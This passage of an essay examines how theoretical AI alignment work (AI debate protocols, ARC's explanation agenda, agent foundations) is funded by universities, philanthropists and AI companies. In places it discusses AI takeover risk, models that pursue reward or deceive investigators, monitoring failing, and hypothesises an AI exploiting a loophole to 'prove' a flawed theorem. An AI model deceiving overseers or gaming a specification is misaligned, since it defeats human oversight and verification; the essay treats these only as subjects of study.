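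The same three then wrote a simpler set of rules with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls the debaters Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it, 66 in all, support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the method, a single false one could reverse the conclusion, and Bob has only a one-in-50 chance of picking it. The new rules let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

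Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. It is about 4 for Alice's first argument and exactly 50 for her second. Each claim about a paper may rest on further claims. If there are d levels of claims and no step has a sensitivity above ρ, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a lie. With five levels, where each claim rests on 99 others, there would be about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, about 5,000 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a lie with 99 percent probability.

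This improves on the 2025 rules in two ways. The guarantee now holds for every question rather than only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the 2025 rules, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which would make training harder.

Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible. Any method that consults human judges without assuming anything about how they judge needs at least roughly ρᵈ judgements. This is a problem for some kinds of argument, such as a mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, which has a sensitivity of 1,000 because one wrong step ruins it. To do better, theorists would have to make some assumption about the judges. Li and colleagues doubt that the best-known technique from complexity theory would work, because it would require something like reading the code of a human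 mind.

Several kinds of institution funded this paper. Aaronson's philanthropic grant supported Li, a National Science Foundation institute supported Xun, and Google DeepMind employs Brown-Cohen. Without that grant, the paper might have lost one of its two lead authors.

### Doing without the second debater

Theorists at MIT have also taken up a question from the alignment field. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They wanted a method that works with a single untrusted system. They started from a requirement, set by the AI Security Institute's alignment team, that a proof method for AI safety must still work when the task involves consulting something with no mathematical description, such as a person's judgement.

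Other theorists had already proved that no method with one system can do this for every task. Chen and colleagues show that it is possible if the result would stay the same even when a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. Suppose checking a long contract takes 10,000 judgements, and the verdict would stay the same if 1 percent of them were wrong. An AI system that reports a false verdict must then have answered more than 100 of them falsely. A person who checks about 460 answers at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false answer, and a contract ten times as long would need no more checks. The harder part is to stop the system from changing its answers once it learns which ones the person will check. In one version, the system must first send a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers, which commits it to them.

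The Alignment Project supported this research, and Zoe Xi also had a fellowship. Three months later, Li and colleagues showed that the MIT condition is closely related to their own, and is a special case of it for a single step of an argument. Two groups with different funders were comparing theorems on the same question, which rarely happens in agent foundations.

Chen and colleagues assume that the judge has complete instructions for the task and lacks only the time to carry them out. They leave open how to check an AI system on a task that nobody knows how to do, the situation many alignment theorists worry about most.

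### Which questions a department will accept

Research on debate suits an academic career because a doctoral student who improves a debate protocol has a theorem in complexity theory, which a computer science department can judge. A student who spends three years on what should count as an explanation of a neural network may refine the question without producing anything publishable. Journals and hiring committees are organised by discipline, so even a good answer might seem too philosophical for computer scientists and too technical for philosophers.

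Anders Sandberg describes this pressure in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history of the Oxford institute where he worked. In his experience, academic funders prefer research that has prestige, a track record, a clear target and "a clear disciplinary home". In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. It also had to hire people whose work would make sense to outside faculty on the appointment panels.

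The same pressure could distort work that departments do accept. A reader of Aaronson's blog worried that theorists, envious of engineers' success, were shaping their research merely to look important. Aaronson answered that theoretical computer science had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding out whether it could help with alignment too, though he expected theory to play a smaller part than experiment. The worry is reasonable, because a professor with a new alignment grant will look for problems that suit familiar tools. The work on debate is some evidence against it, since it exposed a real error and showed the limits of the existing approach.

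Public science funders pay for theory close to ARC's subject when it comes from an established field. The European Research Council and the Israel Science Foundation funded *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), which applies complexity theory to explanations of AI models' decisions. The German Research Foundation funded *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines how fragile explanations can be when they replace a network with a more understandable one. These grants show that governments will fund mathematics about explaining networks, but not that they would fund someone to pursue ARC's particular plan.

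University physicists have also worked with nonprofit researchers. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) has six authors from Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, and six from universities and research institutes, including Queen Mary University of London and the Perimeter Institute in Canada. A salaried physicist can contribute to such a paper without an alignment grant, at least for a while.

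Workshops help theorists find these questions. In April 2025 the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley held a week of talks with IVADO, a Montréal AI research group, on safety guarantees for language models. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* page lists Irving on debate, Jacob Hilton of ARC on estimating risks from a model's internals, and Shafi Goldwasser on what cryptography can contribute. IVADO paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend, according to its *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025).

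In June 2026 STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, hosted a three-day workshop on trustworthy AI. The organisers argue on the workshop's page, *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, that generative AI has developed largely without their field, and that ideas from cryptography and voting theory already provide practical tools. Their examples include detecting AI-generated content and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. These problems are easier to define than alignment, and companies and regulators want them solved for reasons other than alignment. Such events can recruit people to the field but don't employ them afterwards.

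### Oxford closed an institute that had money

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It studied many long-term questions, including AI safety, and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. One was Daniel Dewey, who later examined MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy.

The Future of Humanity Institute received a little over £4 million in the eleven years to 2016. About 60 percent came from the Oxford Martin School, which the author James Martin had funded, 20 percent from the insurer Amlin, and 20 percent from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg says the second gift was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but the institute never spent a large part of it. The faculty lacked the staff to handle so much hiring, and later stopped the institute from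 hiring at all.

The institute's administrators once counted 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The institute had grown to about 40 staff before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and over the next few years its lead researchers and many younger ones left. Its AI governance team became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

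This is mostly one side's account. Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" in a statement to the philosophy blog *Daily Nous*. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* dismissed the statement as a "non-statement". Sandberg also accepts some responsibility in his history of the institute, concluding that it might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

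Neither a funder's withdrawal nor a published judgement against the research explains the closure. A donor can pay for researchers at a university, but the department controls their contracts. MIRI's theorists were in a similar position in 2024.

### What tenure protects

A department can't easily dismiss a tenured theorist for taking up an unfashionable subject, and the theorist doesn't need to persuade a donor every two years. The Oxford institute's staff did not have this protection, because they were on contracts that the faculty could let expire. Students and postdocs are in much the same position, so tenure may protect a line of research better than it protects the team working on it.

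A professor can rely less on any one funder by drawing on several, as the philosopher Seth Lazar does at the Australian National University. He leads the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which studies the ethics and politics of AI, including what it would take for an AI system to recognise and act on moral reasons. The lab reports a gift of US$480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donor-advised fund, and so mainly from Jaan Tallinn. It also received US$1 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Lazar has a $1 million fellowship from the Australian Research Council, and the lab's *Seth Lazar* page lists Schmidt Sciences, Google and OpenAI among his other funders.

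ANU itself had supported Lazar's earlier project, Humanising Machine Intelligence, promising it more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years, several times Tallinn's later gift. This is the clearest case here of a university funding a whole programme from its own budget. Lazar's group could probably have survived without Tallinn, but its subject already fit within moral and political philosophy. According to MINT Lab, the lab has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, so even a well-supported programme may be tied more to its professor than to its university.

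### Theory inside AI companies

Google DeepMind has a practical reason to study debate, which could provide a training signal for open-ended work. Developers can easily train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation, but have more trouble with tasks such as a social science research project, where even an expert may miss a bad decision. Li and colleagues point out that large-scale training in mathematical reasoning already uses something similar, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Such theory might therefore make models more useful as well as safer, as training on human feedback did. A company has less reason to study how an idealised agent should trust its successor.

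OpenAI also hired a theorist, Aaronson, for safety work in 2022. Ilya Sutskever and others at the company told him that "we tried it and it worked" was no longer good enough for safety, so it mattered what researchers could prove. Aaronson designed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would identify text written by a model. OpenAI never used it, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind later released something very similar. A watermark doesn't align a model, but the episode shows that a company can pay for theory, get a workable result and still leave it unused, partly for commercial reasons.

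OpenAI now seems to prefer experiments when it chooses outside researchers itself. Its Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) reports that fellows receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models for research on subjects such as robustness and privacy. The fellowship gives priority to "empirically grounded" work, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. By contrast, OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project partly to support theory.

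Anthropic's recent research on common failures in small open models, such as deception and hallucination, shows how much easier it is to organise work when progress can be measured. For each failure, the researchers collected one set of tests to improve on, another to hold back, and a third to measure the model's general abilities. Nobody has comparable tests for whether a definition of "agent" is the right one. Anthropic may well do theoretical work too, but progress in theory is hard to measure this way.

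*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams of every kind at under 5 percent of staff at each of the five AI companies it compares, and under 1 percent at one. The companies could afford far more theory, so their priorities are the main limit. A theorist inside a company depends on managers' continued interest, much as MIRI's team depended on Soares and Yudkowsky. But researchers can continue work on published theory without the employers that first supported it. After Irving left the AI Security Institute, Brown-Cohen continued the work on debate with the theorists at Texas and Berkeley.

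### A separate source of money?

Universities mainly host research that sets out to solve alignment, while philanthropists, and now the Alignment Project, fund it. Universities often cover at least part of a professor's salary, and provide students and colleagues who can find mistakes. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding professors' groups, a few professors would probably continue with fewer students, mostly on questions like debate that their disciplines already recognise. That would do little for someone like Abram Demski, who has no university post and works on a question that doesn't fit any department.

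## Is theory underfunded, or is its small budget deserved?

A modest increase in funding for theory is easier to defend than a large one. The work has a small chance of mattering a great deal, and it is cheap. ARC spent about $4.5 million in 2024, excluding its transfer to METR. But people who know ARC's research well disagree widely about how small that chance is, and few people can do such work at any salary. Having more funders would make theorists' funding more secure only if those funders decided independently. AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce, but they are still weak at judging which research is worth doing.

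### From 20 percent to 19.6

Christiano estimates in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He argues for the work as insurance in case existing methods break down, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He puts the chance of this happening before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent.

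Christiano thinks existing methods may well all fail at once. Developers can adjust training in the hope that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but very capable models might learn to pursue whatever earns reward in training, regardless of the adjustments. Monitoring stops working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out. Better detection would warn developers of a problem without giving them a way to fix it. They would then have months or years, in the middle of a crisis, to invent a fix, and Christiano wants some of that thinking done in advance.

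He does not fully explain how ARC's 10 percent chance of success becomes a 0.4-point reduction in risk, but the following invented figures are consistent with his. Suppose existing methods have a 25 percent chance of breaking down, and the chance of takeover if they do is 40 percent. That accounts for 10 of the 20 points of risk. The other 10 come from cases where the methods could have worked but developers applied them badly. Suppose also that success at ARC would remove all the risk from existing methods breaking down, and that there is a 40 percent chance nobody else would have found the solution in time. ARC's work then removes 10 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.4 points.

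| Change to the example | Reduction in takeover risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 points |
| Existing methods have a 20% chance of breaking down | 0.32 points |
| Existing methods have a 30% chance of breaking down | 0.48 points |
| ARC is essential in 20% of cases, not 40% | 0.20 points |
| ARC has a 1% chance of success, not 10% | 0.04 points |

ARC's chance of success matters most, because informed people disagree about it most. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* that ARC's staff usually give their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. He considers that much too high. If his own estimate were 1 percent, the benefit would be a tenth of Christiano's figure.

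Reducing the probability of an AI takeover by even 0.04 percentage points would seem well worth the money. If a takeover killed one person in ten, that reduction would save about 320,000 lives on average. But the same reasoning would justify almost any project whose founders could claim a one percent chance of success, so a funder has to compare projects with each other.

Christiano's own estimates suggest a strong alternative to funding ARC. In the example, half the risk comes from developers applying workable methods badly, and a project that reduced that half by 4 percent would do as much good as ARC. Christiano thinks technical people should work on reducing this kind of risk by default. He also thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to fundamentally new methods. His view supports funding ARC but also keeping theory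 a small part of the field.

### Other arguments for mathematical work

Defenders of mathematical safety research point out that nobody knows how much time is left. Theorists will have longer to produce something useful if AI progress slows or governments slow it down, and very fast progress would make every approach less likely to succeed. This is true, but short timelines still hurt theory more than they hurt a monitoring tool that a developer could install next month.

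Another argument for funding theory is that aligning the first systems as capable as people may not be enough. One mathematician compares the alignment problem to a series of waves that must be survived one after another. Intuitions from today's language models may fail for later systems, much as everyday intuitions failed physicists when they began to study atoms. Mathematics might then be one of the few ways left to reason about those systems.

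Defenders also argue that people who are good at mathematics are not always as good at deep learning experiments. If so, paying one of them to do theory may not deprive the field of an experimenter. This supports having a small theory budget, but it also limits how much the budget could usefully grow. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. It would have spent anything beyond that on prizes for open technical questions.

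The claim that theory has already proved useful is harder to assess. Defenders of theory say experimenters now study problems that theorists described years earlier, such as deceptive AI systems and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once somebody optimises for it. Critics reply that the early work on these problems was mostly informal argument, with little mathematics. The examples support funding people to think carefully about future systems, which is part of theoretical alignment research, but they don't show that the theorems were worth the money.

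Some defenders add that mathematical work is unlikely to speed up the development of dangerous AI. That may be true of agent foundations, but a reader of Christiano's post doubted that it is true of ARC's work. If ARC could find a compact explanation of how a network performs a difficult task, a developer might use it to build a more efficient network.

### What a decade has produced

Theoretical alignment research has achieved little so far. Logical induction is still impractical, and ARC's best result covers networks with random weights. Christiano says that by its own standard, ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the tiny ones in its AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone. One AlgZoo network that ARC only partly understands has 432 parameters, while ARC eventually wants to explain models with a trillion.

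Matolcsi is also struck by how much mathematics ARC would need to invent. People have long used heuristic arguments, but no one has created a formal language for them. He thinks ARC's attempts to create one have not got very far, and says it has given that work lower priority to focus on what matters more immediately for neural networks.

However, a researcher at ARC wrote on its website that the organization's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. Slow progress would be ambiguous evidence about whether theory deserves more funding, because a field with a few dozen people would move slowly even if its questions were good. ARC's promise to drop any method that scales worse than training itself is more useful to donors because it gives them a specific test for failure.

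Theorists have also had trouble connecting their work to real models. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor's reaction to ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has learned. The visitor found the problem philosophically sensible but struggled to turn it into experiments on current models. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because ARC's newer aim of beating random sampling is much easier to test.

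Another reader of Christiano's post doubted that complete success would be enough. Whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and what else changed in the meantime. Someone could know everything about the employee's brain and still lack those facts. Similarly, a full account of a network's computation would not reveal which parts matter for alignment.

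Christiano proposes asking practical questions instead of trying to find alignment inside the network. For example, developers could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but the method fails if the model could also deceive the investigators. Christiano has ideas for handling such cases but says they are far from complete.

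A donor doesn't have to accept the 10 percent figure to think ARC is worth supporting. Jacob Hilton thinks the best argument for its research is the intermediate goal of developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expects such a theory to be useful for something even if ARC's present plan for alignment fails. Matolcsi, though pessimistic, sees a decent chance that the work will yield a useful experimental technique along the way. But on that basis, ARC competes with ordinary research on how networks work, which has many more researchers and closer links to current models.

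### The reviewers' twenty years

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. Halfway through that period, deep learning is clearly the leading route, and the advisers' scenario looks likely, though the timing is not settled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI has not yet changed the whole economy, as "transformative" implies, but systems this good at mathematics make such a change before 2036 much easier to imagine.

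This should considerably lower the value of agent foundations for someone who agreed with the advisers. Suppose the research has a 5 percent chance of helping if transformative AI comes later or by another route, and a 0.5 percent chance if it comes soon through deep learning. A person who thought the second scenario 30 percent likely in 2016 would have given the research a 3.65 percent chance of helping. If that person now thinks the scenario 90 percent likely, the chance falls to 0.95 percent, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

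The numbers make little difference to someone who never accepted the advisers' premise. The advisers predicted that the theory would be of little use in a particular scenario, and the arrival of that scenario does not show that they were right about the theory. Their verdict also does not cover all theoretical work. ARC and the researchers working on debate assume that powerful AI will consist of trained neural networks. Christiano was one of the advisers in 2016, and his own programme relies on theory being useful in the same case where the panel expected agent foundations to fail.

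### One funder or five

Even research that deserves its budget can lose it when a funder leaves. If a theory group has only one funder, who has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year, the group has a 20 percent chance of losing its whole budget that year. If five funders each pay a fifth of the budget and decide independently, with the same 20 percent chance of leaving, the group loses over half its money only if at least three leave in the same year. The chance of that is about 5.8 percent.

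| Funders | Chance of losing over half the budget in a year | Chance of losing any of it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Five, deciding independently | 5.8% | 67% |
| Five, all following one adviser | 20% | 20% |
| Five, following the adviser half the time | 13% | 44% |

The average loss in every row is a fifth of the budget. Having five independent funders replaces a rare, disastrous loss with frequent smaller ones, which a group can survive by using its reserves or delaying a hire. If all five follow the same adviser, they behave like one funder, and the group does five sets of paperwork without reducing its risk.

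The benefit also depends on replacing the funders who leave. If a group with five funders replaces each one who leaves, it has about a 26 percent chance of losing over half its budget in a single year at some point in the next five years, compared with 67 percent for a group with one funder. But if the group with five never replaces any, there is an 80 percent chance that at least three of them will have left after five years. A group with several funders therefore has to keep fundraising, which takes time that a small team might prefer to spend on research.

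Real funders fall between the independent and the identical cases. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Another estimate is that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate such grants. Separate funds can share a source of money, as when Open Philanthropy supplied almost half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income. They can also share people. Oliver Habryka, who assessed Kosoy's work for the Long-Term Future Fund, says in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he also built the process the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses.

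New donors might not solve this. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which could far exceed all previous giving to AI safety, but the pledges are not legally binding. If the new donors relied on the same few dozen evaluators, theorists would have more sources of money, but largely the same people would judge their work. Some critics also expect donors whose wealth comes from an AI company to favour research that fits the company's view of safety.

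### Herding and self-censorship

Funders can herd without intending to. When grantmakers can't follow the mathematics, they rely mainly on references and earlier grants, so one funder's approval can lead to another's. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Judging by their grants, funders follow one another less than one might fear. Most of MIRI's other donors kept giving after Open Philanthropy published its criticism. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far more money for theory than in 2024, while Open Philanthropy was mainly requesting experimental work. The two largest philanthropic funders of this research sometimes disagree, and that protects theorists more than the number of separate grants does.

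Self-censorship is harder to study. Open Philanthropy described a related problem in 2016, writing that MIRI's manner had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. That pressure came from colleagues' opinions rather than from a funder. But by listing the problem among its reservations about the grant, Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI a financial reason to be more careful in public.

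MIRI was still willing to argue with its largest funder. Soares published a long reply to the reviews, and the funder's next grant to MIRI was two and a half times as large on an annual basis. ARC supported Matolcsi in writing about the weaknesses of its plan, although much of what he wrote was negative. These cases are encouraging, but open disagreements are the easiest to find. Researchers who drop a question to avoid upsetting a donor, or who never apply for a grant, leave no record.

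### What patrons do well

Philanthropic funders can act quickly, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its advances, and they can be patient, as Open Philanthropy was with MIRI. They can also fund work because it is unusual. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI was exceptionally pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and thought it useful for some people to focus on how those approaches could go wrong. Few academic panels would probably count such a difference of opinion in an applicant's favour.

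Some people in the field argue that governments would either divide the money on political grounds or defer to whichever experts represent the consensus. They think early donors understood the problem well enough to pick useful work themselves. This view underrates public funding, since universities have long supported specialised research that politicians don't understand. It may also give donors too much credit, since they often judge quality by superficial signs.

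Patronage depends heavily on trust. Habryka says very rich people look for someone they already know well to manage their giving, because a stranger might try to extract millions from them. As a result, a strange idea has a much better chance if its author knows the right people. Habryka would like a way to distribute money that requires less trust. Alignment researchers have discussed a proposal to let established people each choose five others to fund for two years, no questions asked. More people would then make funding decisions, though an outsider would still have to impress an insider.

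More openness would help theorists as well. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticises the grantmaker Longview for very low transparency. Elsewhere, it recommends, among other things, a public database of grants, a focus area for agent foundations, and another for using automated researchers on alignment problems whose solutions nobody can easily check.

### Cheap proofs

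Deep learning systems may advance too quickly for theory to be ready in time, but they also make some theoretical work cheaper. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model's price as $50 per million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. At that price, $10,000, roughly a month's pay for an alignment researcher, would buy 200 million tokens, more than a theorist could write or check in a lifetime.

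Difficult problems can still be expensive. Scientific American describes a test in which systems combining several models sometimes cost almost $1,000 to run and got the answer wrong. The best system solved six or seven problems out of ten. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid worries that grant proposals will start to include large sums for tokens from technology companies.

ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and ARC has invited expressions of interest from automation engineers while also looking for researchers. If ARC's plan to automate technical work succeeds, it could test many more ideas without hiring many more mathematicians.

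How much money AI saves depends on how much of a theorist's time goes into proofs. Suppose a project costs $1 million, with $400,000 going to proofs and $600,000 to working out what to prove. If AI cuts the cost of proofs by 90 percent, the project still costs $640,000. Even if proofs were free, it would cost $600,000 unless AI also helped with the rest.

### Choosing what to prove

Logical induction shows the difference between the two kinds of work. Given a precise statement of the theorem, a modern AI system might well prove that an algorithm exists whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit. But MIRI's researchers first had to decide that resistance to such traders was a good way to describe reasonable beliefs about mathematics, and a proof checker could not have verified that choice.

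A bad choice of theorem can lead to a correct proof of something useless. The first version of ARC's matching sampling principle allowed an "explanation" of a network to simply state the answer. An AI system told to prove that version might have used this loophole to succeed at once, leaving ARC no closer to understanding a network. A researcher would still have had to notice that the theorem did not express what ARC wanted.

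Quick proofs can help with this too. If a theorist can learn within an hour that a proposed definition has an absurd consequence, it becomes practical to try twenty definitions instead of two. But somebody has to recognise that the consequence is absurd and decide which of the remaining definitions is worth a year's work.

Several research groups have begun to measure whether AI can make such choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

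People also found the task hard. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after pairs of researchers had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77 percent only for proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This is a problem for funders as much as for AI, because many real grant decisions are between projects of similar quality.

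A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the reader's calculation, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used few tokens and could not search the web. The proposals were also empirical, and a model had written them. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about theory, where researchers often choose between two definitions and no experiment could settle the choice.

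*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what theorists do. It tests models on questions that neither experiments nor proofs can readily settle. In one part, models judge arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Another part checks whether their opinions are consistent, for instance whether a model ever rates two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them alone. The best model scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

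A third part of the index uses 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including cases where someone predicts the model's choice or the model interacts with copies of itself. These questions are close to the problems that started agent foundations, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly. Because experts had already written the questions and agreed on the answers, the score shows that models can reason well about known puzzles, but not whether they would invent such puzzles. The scores for judging arguments are limited in a different way, since a single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments.

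*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well models invent research projects by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers in four areas of computer science had gone on to study. The models were better at finding the general directions that people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, judged the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. This is discouraging for theorists who hope to supply the broad idea and leave the rest to a model. None of the four areas was alignment theory, but there is little reason to expect models to do better in a field with far fewer published examples.

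Models do much better when they can measure their progress. Anthropic found that AI agents could reduce measurable failures such as deception in small models, and that the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. This may widen the gap between empirical and theoretical alignment research. A donor who can buy rapid progress on measurable failures will want a good reason to pay people to look for the right definition. But if AI takes over much of the measurable work, paying for human judgement about the rest becomes a better use of money.

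### Paying the companies

Theorists once needed little more than a salary, but those who rely on AI also depend on the company that supplies it. ARC's job description for its automation lead includes securing access to models and computing power. A company can raise its prices or reserve its best model for its own staff, and a small nonprofit has little bargaining power. Competition gives some protection for now, since OpenAI priced Astra the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

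The suppliers also have an interest in what the theorists find. ARC wants to be able to show when a model's good behaviour will fail, and the first models it would examine might belong to the companies whose tools it uses. If a supplier objects, a group that pays the list price can switch to another more easily than a group that relies on donated computing, which Amazon and Anthropic have already contributed to the Alignment Project.
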